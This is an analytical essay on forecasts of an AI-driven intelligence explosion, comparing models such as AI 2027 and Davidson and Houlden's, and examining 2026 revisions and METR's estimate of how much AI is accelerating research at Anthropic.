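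How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power. If companies readily switch to whichever becomes cheaper, each can replace the other, but if they keep buying the two in fixed proportions, a shortage of chips would hold back even an unlimited number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Tadepalli describes the estimates as ranging from no substitution to easy substitution.

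The key question is how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose software becomes ten times as efficient. If researchers can still learn what they need by training models of the same ability as before, they can run ten times as many experiments on the same chips. But if each experiment needs a fixed fraction of the largest training run's computing power, they can run no more than before, because the largest run also uses the more efficient software. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is not possible in the second case, but that it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

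Forethought gives several reasons to expect small experiments to be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could also find bugs before starting an experiment, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and compare its result with every earlier one. They might favour methods that need little computing power, such as better instructions for a model or better software around it.

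The GPT-4 example is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that researchers could predict how a known method would perform at a larger scale, not that they could use small experiments to find out which new methods would work there. A 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which both Chan and Cunningham draw on, suggests that this is much harder. It estimates that the efficiency of a model's main training has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains with little, so a laboratory that tested ideas only in small experiments might have overlooked it.

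Gundlach's result also affects r. If many past improvements worked only because training runs kept getting larger, software progress would slow once the hardware stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case where better algorithms raise a model's capabilities only up to a limit set by the computing power for training, after which further ideas are useless until the company gets more chips. They also offer another explanation, which is that researchers may have looked for ideas that would work at large scale because their companies expected to have more computing power every year. With fixed hardware, they would look for other ideas and might find them. It is hard to tell from the historical data which explanation is right, because computing power grew throughout.

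### Training runs and steps in sequence

More chips would let a company run more experiments side by side, but some steps would still have to wait for others. The most obvious wait is for large training runs to finish. Forethought argues that these runs would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because companies can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten them. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can make a two-month run three times shorter and still use ten times as much effective compute. If it did this every time, its runs would take two months, then about three weeks, then about one week, and all of them together would take at most three months.

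This would require researchers to first find another thirtyfold gain in efficiency for each new model. Any gain that a company uses to shorten training runs is unavailable for making the next model more capable. A more modest workaround is to keep improving an existing model through fine-tuning and better tools, which take much less time than training a new one. Chan and colleagues report no direct evidence on how much the time-consuming steps would slow research, and they consider it unclear how much the workarounds can help.

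Only so many people or AI systems can usefully work on research at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In an AI laboratory, some calculations within an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips don't shorten the experiment the way faster chips would.

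The Jones law leaves out this limit. Even with a λ of 1/3, a millionfold increase in researchers makes progress a hundred times faster, and a large enough increase can produce any pace. Trammell thinks a field can instead use only a limited number of researchers at any time, and that this maximum depends on its tools for dividing up work and combining the results. Research input is then the smaller of the supply of researchers and this maximum.

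Better tools can raise the maximum. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of automated researchers, the original condition on r still applies. If it rises more slowly, it can turn an explosion into steady growth. Suppose the maximum rises by a factor of only 2^0.8, or about 1.74, when software efficiency doubles. Once the maximum is the constraint, 0.8 times r has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. An r of 1.4 would be high enough, but 1.2 would not.

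Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately, so switching to them might raise the maximum a great deal at once. But copies of today's models tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did together. He suggests giving ever larger groups of AI systems the same research problem for a fixed period to see when adding more only duplicates work. Researchers have barely studied the question, so the maximum could be too high to matter for years or low enough to constrain progress almost immediately.

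### Scarce data

AI models also need training data. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text is likely to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Companies have partly solved this problem in mathematics and coding by letting models attempt problems, checking the answers automatically and training the models on the results.

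The method suits much of AI research, where a system can change some code and measure whether a model improves. It suits biology less well, because an answer may require weeks of experiments with living cells. A year's worth of research on AI software might therefore bring large gains in coding and much smaller ones in medicine. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. This could give people more time before some dangers arrive, but probably not before those from coding skills, such as cyberattacks.

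### How suddenly the multiplier would rise

The work that AI can't do shrinks as the systems improve, so the multiplier might rise gradually over many years or quickly at the end. In a rough research note, *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) define the transition as beginning when a 1% increase in AI researchers first adds more than a tenth as much to the pace of progress as a 1% increase in human researchers, and ending when it adds more than nine-tenths as much. They think the transition could take anything from months to decades.

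They expect the transition in software to be gradual, mainly because training runs are slow and companies will automate research tasks one after another. It should still be quicker than the transition in chipmaking, because the tasks are less varied, a lot of data about them is available online, and none involve handling physical objects.

Gradual automation can still make the multiplier rise abruptly. Suppose AI does its share of the tasks at no cost, people can concentrate on the rest, and nothing can replace their remaining work. The multiplier is then 2 when AI does half of the tasks, 5 when it does 80%, 10 when it does 90% and 100 when it does 99%. If AI's share rises from zero by ten percentage points a year, the multiplier reaches 2 after five years and 10 after nine, then rises more in the tenth year than in the previous nine combined. If tasks could substitute for each other more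 easily, more of the rise would come earlier. Losses from parallel work would make the rise smaller.

The supply of AI labour limits how far research can eventually speed up. Chan and colleagues estimate this supply by dividing the amount of text OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the amount a model generates to do a day's worth of research. If systems as good as expert researchers needed no more computing power than today's models, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. For a company with 2,000 researchers, 20 million would be a ten-thousandfold increase, which would speed up research about twentyfold with a λ of 1/3, or a thousandfold with a λ of 3/4, before allowing for slow experiments and training runs.

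The first systems to match experts may be very expensive to run. Forethought considers a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. A company might then automate all its research without an immediate jump in pace, and the multiplier would rise more gradually as the systems became cheaper.

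Davidson and colleagues collect estimates of the initial speed-up in software that range from twofold to twentyfold, and call them very speculative. Even twentyfold is far below what the number of automated researchers alone might suggest. Davidson and colleagues expect automating chip production to have a smaller initial effect, because new chip factories take years to build. More chips would ease the shortage of computing power for experiments, but most of them would arrive well after the first speed-up in software.

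## Forecasts that turn years of research into months

Several forecasters have estimated how much research remains and when AI systems would finish it. Tom Davidson built an early model of this kind in 2023. He divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to get from AI that does 20% of them to AI that does all of them. In the model, research speeds up as AI takes over more tasks. With Davidson's settings, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost everything people can) arrives in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and AI Futures Project reports that the same model with updated figures gives median arrival dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

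### 118 years of research in ten months

Kokotajlo and Lifland begin their takeoff forecast in March 2027, when a company in the *AI 2027* scenario builds a "superhuman coder". This system does the work of the company's best programmer at thirty times the speed, and the company can run thirty copies for every human researcher. The next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, does the same for all of AI research. The last two milestones are a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than the best human researcher, and artificial superintelligence, which is far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

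Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long a fixed human staff with fixed hardware would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI. They also estimated the progress multiplier at each milestone, which rises from 5 to 25, 250 and then 2,000. The table converts these estimates into calendar time and compares the results with the medians from their simulation.

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar months | Published median in months |
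|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Whole takeoff | 118 | 5 to 2,000 | 10.3 | about 13 |

The conversion assumes that the multiplier rises geometrically within each gap, so that equal amounts of research multiply it by equal factors. If a gap contains G human-only years and the multiplier rises from a to b, the calendar time is

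T = G · (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the gap after the superhuman coder, this gives 4 · (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or about 0.40 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland say that their simulation interpolates between the multipliers, but not how. A geometric rise matches their medians for the last two gaps almost exactly, while a linear rise with research would give 2.3 and 1.4 months. The whole takeoff would take 23 months if the multiplier stayed at its starting value until the end of each gap, but only 3.4 months if it jumped to its final value at the start of each gap.

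Nearly half of the ten months passes before the superhuman AI researcher arrives, although that stage accounts for only 4 of the 118 years of research. The central result therefore depends much more on the early estimates than on the later ones. Doubling the 95 years to 190 would add less than two months, while lowering the superhuman coder's multiplier from 5 to 2 would add about four months. The result also depends on the multiplier continuing to rise. If slow experiments or a shortage of chips held it at 25, the takeoff would last about five years.

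### Why the published dates are later

Counting from the start of March 2027, the conversion gives late July 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, November 2027 for the superintelligent AI researcher and early January 2028 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates are July 2027, November 2027 and April 2028, so the first two agree with the conversion and the third is three months later.

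For the gap after the superhuman coder, they give a 15% chance that no research is needed, because the system might already be a superhuman researcher. The four years are the median of the other 85% of cases. Including the cases that need no research lowers the median calendar time from 4.8 months to about 4.0, which is consistent with the published figure of 0.3 years (3.0 to 4.2 months, allowing for rounding). The 90th percentile is also consistent, since the formula gives between 11 and 12 months and the published figure is 0.95 years (11.4 months).

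The later date for superintelligence has a different cause. When the distributions for each stage are wide and lopsided, the median total time can exceed the sum of the stage medians. Suppose each of three stages is independently equally likely to take 1, 2 or 30 months. Each stage has a median of 2 months, so the medians add up to 6. But there is a 70% chance that at least one stage takes 30 months, and the median total is 33 months.

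Kokotajlo and Lifland's distributions are far wider than that. Their 80% interval for the human-only time between the superintelligent researcher and superintelligence runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Their medians for the three gaps add up to about nine months, but their median for the whole takeoff is about thirteen months. They give at least a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives after 2100. The research times for the later gaps account for most of the spread, though they barely change the central estimate.

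### Three years of progress in one

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how far software would improve on a fixed stock of chips, rather than how much research lies between named milestones. The model starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with thirty equally capable AI systems, each thinking thirty times as fast.

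Their answer depends mainly on three uncertain inputs. The first is the initial speed-up, which they put at 2 to 32 times the pace of software progress in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The second is r, the returns to research, which they reduced to allow for the shortage of computing power for experiments. They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is how much more efficient software could become before reaching fundamental limits, which they guessed was 6 to 16 factors of ten.

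In their model, each doubling of software efficiency takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p represents the diminishing returns to extra research labour. The value of r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, it drops to 1 after only a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress slows from then on. Starting from 3, it would stay above 1 for two-thirds of the way. A long acceleration therefore needs both a high r and a distant limit.

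Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. At least three years of AI progress fitted into one year in about 60% of the runs, and at least ten years did in about 20%. At least three years of progress fitted into four months in about 40% of the runs, and at least ten years did in about 10%. They think that thirty years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works.

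The yearly results are close to what the initial speed-up alone would give. Software has supplied only about half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. Achieving that in one year takes an average speed-up of 6, and the chance of drawing an initial speed-up at least that large from the model's range is 60%. Ten years of overall progress takes an average speed-up of 20. The chance of drawing at least that much is 17%, and the model gives 18% before rounding. Over a year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down seem roughly to cancel out. The feedback matters more over four months, since the initial speed-up alone would give three years of progress in only about 21% of runs, and ten years in none.

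There is little evidence for the initial speed-up. In one survey, five researchers from AI companies estimated how much thirty copies of each employee, working thirty times as fast, would speed up overall progress. The average was fivefold when they gave a single figure and fourteenfold when they estimated each source of improvement separately. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same survey for their multiplier of 25, so the two forecasts partly rely on the same evidence despite their different methods.

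### Two kinds of year

A year in Davidson and Houlden's results is a year of AI progress at the recent overall pace, which includes the effects of more chips and researchers. A human-only year in *AI 2027* counts only software work by a fixed staff, and each such year brings less improvement than the last because ideas get harder to find. *AI 2027*'s 118 years in ten months is therefore much closer to Davidson and Houlden's three years in one than it looks.

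By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion faster than the median one in *AI 2027*. They give about the same chance to ten years of progress in one year. This suggests that Kokotajlo and Lifland's 118 years amount to something like ten years of progress at the recent pace. The comparison is loose because the forecasts start from different AI systems. Davidson and Houlden's is less capable than a superhuman AI researcher and probably closer to a superhuman coder.

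Even three years of recent AI progress is a lot. About three years separated GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, from ChatGPT, and about three more separated ChatGPT from o3, which reasons at length before it answers. In the explosion Davidson and Houlden describe, software alone would produce another change of that size, starting from systems that already matched top human experts at AI research.

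Erdil and Barnett, sceptics cited by Davidson and Houlden, doubt that an explosion driven by software would last beyond a single tenfold gain in efficiency. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so if they are right, the explosion might amount to about one year of progress at the recent rate. The two pairs disagree largely about how far software can improve without more hardware, which is the input Davidson and Houlden consider most uncertain.

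### Research taste and the AI Futures Model

In the newer model that AI Futures Project published in December 2025, AI systems first automate coding, then reach the level of the best human researchers, and finally improve each other. After coding, the decisive skill in the model is "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. Better taste lets a company get more from each experiment, even when it already has more programmers than it has the chips to support.

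Davidson and Houlden express progress as an increase in the number of parallel workers. AI Futures Project considers the quality of AI systems' research taste a more natural measure. The objection is reasonable for a laboratory short of chips, but there are decades of data on software efficiency and very little on research taste. AI Futures Project used the speed at which AI had passed through the human range on other skills to estimate how fast taste would improve.

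With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of fully automated coding and a 43% chance within three years. In his own forecast, he raised these to 30% and 60% because he thought the model's omissions outweighed any delays he might have overlooked. The model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy, as well as researchers' ability to switch to ideas that need less computing power.

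The takeoff is slower than in *AI 2027* mainly because of the new estimate for research taste. In the older forecast, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 70% as long as the previous one. In the new model's median case, each would take 20% longer if research taste were the only thing improving. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold increase in the multiplier, or about ten doublings, takes a little over three months under the older estimate and 26 months under the new one. Growth in computing power would reduce the second figure.

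The evidence does not show which ratio is right. In 38% of the new model's simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in *AI 2027*. A modest change in how fast taste is assumed to improve can therefore determine whether takeoff lasts months or years.

With Lifland's median inputs, the new model also delayed the start of takeoff, moving the arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. The older model had assumed that software did not get harder to improve, so if AI doubled the pace of research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever. The older model also had a bug that overstated the speed-up from intermediate systems. These errors affected the forecast of when takeoff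 would start, not the conversion from 118 years to ten months.

### Guessed inputs and exact dates

The main criticism of these forecasts is that they make guesses look like precise results. A date such as November 2027 implies precision to within a month, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's inputs are much rougher.

Take the 19 years between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that people would have put ten years of research into the field by the time AI matched a company's median researcher. They guessed that another five would take it to the level of the best. They had defined the next gap as twice as large in terms of skill, so it needed twice as many doublings of the cumulative research. If x is the guess of five years, the human-only time for the next gap is

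(10 + x) · ((10 + x)/10)² − (10 + x)

With x at 5, the result is about 19 years. With x at 10, it is 60 years, and the gap takes more than eleven calendar months instead of 3.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for x runs from 1 to 25, which gives results from 2.3 to almost 400 years, so a 25-fold uncertainty in the guess becomes an uncertainty of about 170-fold in the result.

The multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher has a similar problem. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways such a system could speed up research, guessed the size of each and multiplied the guesses. The same method had given 5 for the superhuman coder, but here it gave 417. They wrote that this "feels too high" and relied on two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. One used small informal surveys and a guess about how much progress would suffer because copies of an AI system think alike. The other started from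 the five-person survey. Both used the same estimate of how much better a company would do if everyone matched its best researcher, so their agreement is weaker support for the multiplier than it seems.

Three people consulted through FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a median of 11.5 human-only years for the gap that Kokotajlo and Lifland put at 19. But their median calendar time was longer, at one year compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3 years. They expected less research to be necessary and evidently expected AI to speed it up far less.

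The forecasters mostly accept the criticism of their inputs. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast relied substantially on intuition because there was too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. AI Futures Project also says that many of its inputs are intuitive guesses, but argues that a model lets readers see and replace them. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on how fast takeoff will be than on when it will begin. Davidson and Houlden put little faith in their specific numbers, but defend the broader finding that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before, and might be more than ten times as fast.

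This is a good defence of building models, and the *AI 2027* models were open enough for their builders to find and explain some of their mistakes. It is a weaker defence of publishing dates to the month, because small changes in judgment can move those dates by years. Kokotajlo reported that if METR's time horizon grew at a constant exponential rate, rather than the accelerating rate he preferred, his date for fully automated coding would move from 2029 to 2034. If that constant rate were a doubling every four months, as it had been recently, the date would be 2030.

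METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median forecast is that AI will be doing over 99% of AI research in late 2032, and in most of its simulations research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. These results don't rely on the fully automated coding or superhuman research taste behind the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model. The prospect of a very large speed-up within a decade therefore doesn't depend on the details of that model, though METR's model still assumes that computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates.

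### Revisions during 2026

The forecasts changed repeatedly in 2026 as forecasters got new measurements and reconsidered their guesses. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. By July, further data had raised the figure to about 75%.

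In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes this partly to newer models and a faster trend in METR's time horizon. But Kokotajlo had also lowered his guess about how long a task AI would have to complete, with 80% reliability, before a company could automate its coding. He reduced it from three years of human work to one because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

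By August the forecasters were looking for a better measure than the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers, and came to prefer the programmer speedup as a measure. Their expected dates became only slightly earlier.

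The largest revision followed in November, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the estimate to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this by November had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Before the revision, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

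To update the model, the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher was then February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because the simulations that met both conditions had slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

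Selecting simulations in this way may not fix the model. If the model missed the speed-up because some of its inputs were wrong, the surviving simulations may have better inputs, but they will still share any flaw in how the model describes the research process. Lifland and colleagues considered both explanations and reached no firm conclusion. One of their simpler extrapolations is more persuasive because it assumes no further acceleration. It extends the recent pace in a straight line and still reaches a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, provided that the estimate of the recent pace is right and research taste keeps improving at a matching rate.

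Outsiders disagree about how much to trust that estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence for the estimate as commercially sensitive, so few people could check it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

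Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the systems can handle only much shorter tasks in messy real work than in tests with clear right answers. The length of task that AI could complete at 80% reliability inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implies.

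Naam's comparison counts most heavily against forecasts based on the time horizon. It also matters for the November revision, because METR judged the pace at Anthropic by scores on well-specified tests. If those scores rise faster than the ability to do real research, the superhuman AI researcher will arrive later than the straight-line extrapolation suggests.

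## How much AI speeds up AI research today

The November revision assumed that AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's staff said AI made them about twelve times as productive, and the company had reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code as before. These three figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

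AI usually speeds up individual tasks more than research as a whole, and research more than overall progress. Suppose AI makes staff twelve times faster at their own work, but that work took up only half of the research cycle, with the other half spent waiting for experiments. By Amdahl's law, research becomes 1.8 times as fast. If software research supplies half of overall progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate, overall progress becomes only 1.4 times as fast. If the staff's own work had taken up two-thirds of the cycle, research would be 2.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.8 times as fast.

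Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern in software development in 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but finished releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The study covers software in general, so it doesn't give a figure for AI laboratories.

One reason for the gap is that code can work without being good enough to use. In a test reported in METR's *Notes*, a collection of its rougher research, AI agents fixed problems in existing software projects, and the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. Another reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) therefore asked AI users separately about speed, meaning how much less time a task takes, and value, meaning how much more useful work gets done. A researcher who makes a chart in five minutes instead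 of an hour works twelve times faster, but gains little value if nobody needed the chart.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic says that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. If coding used to take half the research cycle and AI now did 80% of it without taking up any human time, research would be about 1.7 times as fast. If people spent half the time they saved on instructing the AI and checking its code, research would be only 1.25 times as fast.

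Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. The figures include results from an internal test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The gain in skill is impressive, but code that can become 52 times as fast probably started out very inefficient. Anthropic can't expect a speedup anywhere near that large from code its engineers have already spent years improving.

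Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's eightfold increase in code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies a large gain. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and concludes that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. He says that others at METR disagree.

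A simple model shows how he could be right. Suppose research depends equally on code and on everything else, so that output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then gives 2.8 times as much research. But if AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the effective increase in code is only fourfold, and research output doubles.

Code and other work might also be poor substitutes for each other. One comment on Kwa's argument considers the extreme case where research needs the two in fixed proportions and coding takes half of a researcher's time. Even instant coding could then at most double the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase therefore means either that researchers can substitute code for other work or that much of the extra code is wasted. Another comment describes a team that tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones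 about as often. Kwa's result depends heavily on how useful the additional code is, which line counts don't measure.

Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from under 1% in February. The estimate covers more than code, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If the 26% took no human time and AI did not help with the rest, people would finish the whole workload about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be lower, because people supervise the work that Claude leads, or higher, because they use AI for much of the rest.

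### Asking researchers and running experiments

The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack in October 2026. Staff used emoji to report how productive the most capable internal model made them. The average was about twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

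Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how strong a claim of fourfold productivity is if taken literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and losing them but having every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. According to the post, it is very unlikely that AI was worth that much to Anthropic. People answering a quick poll probably think of the tasks AI helps with most, and few of them have recently done a normal week's work without it.

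METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for similar reasons. Anthropic had used the survey in its February risk report to support its view that AI was not close to automating research. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the wording unhelpful. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the models of the time was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

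A randomised experiment would normally be better. Researchers could randomly allow or forbid AI for each task and compare how long the tasks take. When METR tried this with software developers, some were unwilling to submit tasks they might have to do without AI, and one compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber (METR 2026).

This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose AI makes half of all tasks five times faster and doesn't speed up the rest. If developers leave the tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, it will show no speedup. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, since developers might be more willing to follow the rules for a limited time.

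### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of an AI company's research pace so far. In it, METR looked for a speedup in the models themselves. About two and a half full-time people worked on the study between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. They did not try out the unreleased models.

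Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A well-specified task has a result that a program or a language model can grade. METR was less sure what the acceleration meant for work with vaguer goals, which includes a lot of research.

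The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR plotted each model's score against time and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. For unreleased models, the date when most employees got access was especially useful, because a model can affect research as soon as staff start using it. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

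That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on the choice of scale, because a benchmark score has no natural unit. A rise from 150 to 155 represents as much progress as a rise from 145 to 150 only if the index correctly measures how much harder the additional tasks are. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

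When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the difference. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's measured progress before late 2025 was also relatively slow, so some of the acceleration may be a return to a more normal pace.

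### A faster trend or a single jump

A large one-off improvement can look like a faster trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of progress within two months of the previous model's release. If a laboratory makes eight months of progress in two months and keeps its old pace for the rest of the year, it makes 18 months of progress that year, or 1.5 times the usual amount. If it keeps the old pace through the next year too, its average over the two years is only 1.25 times that pace.

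A jump of this kind is hard to rule out using only the publicly released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, accepts that someone looking only at those models could see a step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors.) METR could also use three newer unreleased models, which finished training between July and October.

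These newer models are the best public evidence for a lasting change, because adding them raised the estimate. If progress had returned to its old pace after the jump, adding them should have lowered it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7-fold acceleration when it released a model called Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that were still unreleased. But three models over a few months are a short series, and the benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already solve most of the tasks.

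### AI's share of the acceleration

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, by October 2026, but it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more ideas.

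METR's guess can be turned into a progress multiplier. Let the earlier pace be 1, with half of it from software and half from computing power, and let p be the pace now. If AI causes 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be

1 + 0.2 · (p − 1)

Dividing p by this gives the speedup in overall progress. For the multiplier on software research, the half that comes from computing power has to be subtracted from both paces:

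(p − 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.2 · (p − 1))

| Pace compared with 2024–2025 | Overall speedup from AI | Multiplier on software research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The middle row matches the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. In that row, a year of Anthropic's software research equals about two years of effective research time at the same company without AI. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the values in the middle row would fall to 1.3 and 1.5. The multiplier would be somewhat higher if measured against a world without any AI tools, because Anthropic was already using AI to write code before October 2025.

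METR's finding about computing power doesn't rule out that Anthropic put more chips into experiments, which would speed up research without any help from AI. Anthropic may also have spent much more on running AI agents. Any speedup from that counts as AI's contribution, but progress would slow if the company could not keep increasing the spending. Estimating the multiplier therefore requires figures for all these inputs, and those figures are not public.

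Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the details could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster.

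There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It kept control of its conclusions and took no payment from Anthropic, although it got free access to the company's models. It had also thought beforehand that a large acceleration was unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on computing power. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work. Still, outsiders cannot test the guess of 80%, and Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about AI's share.

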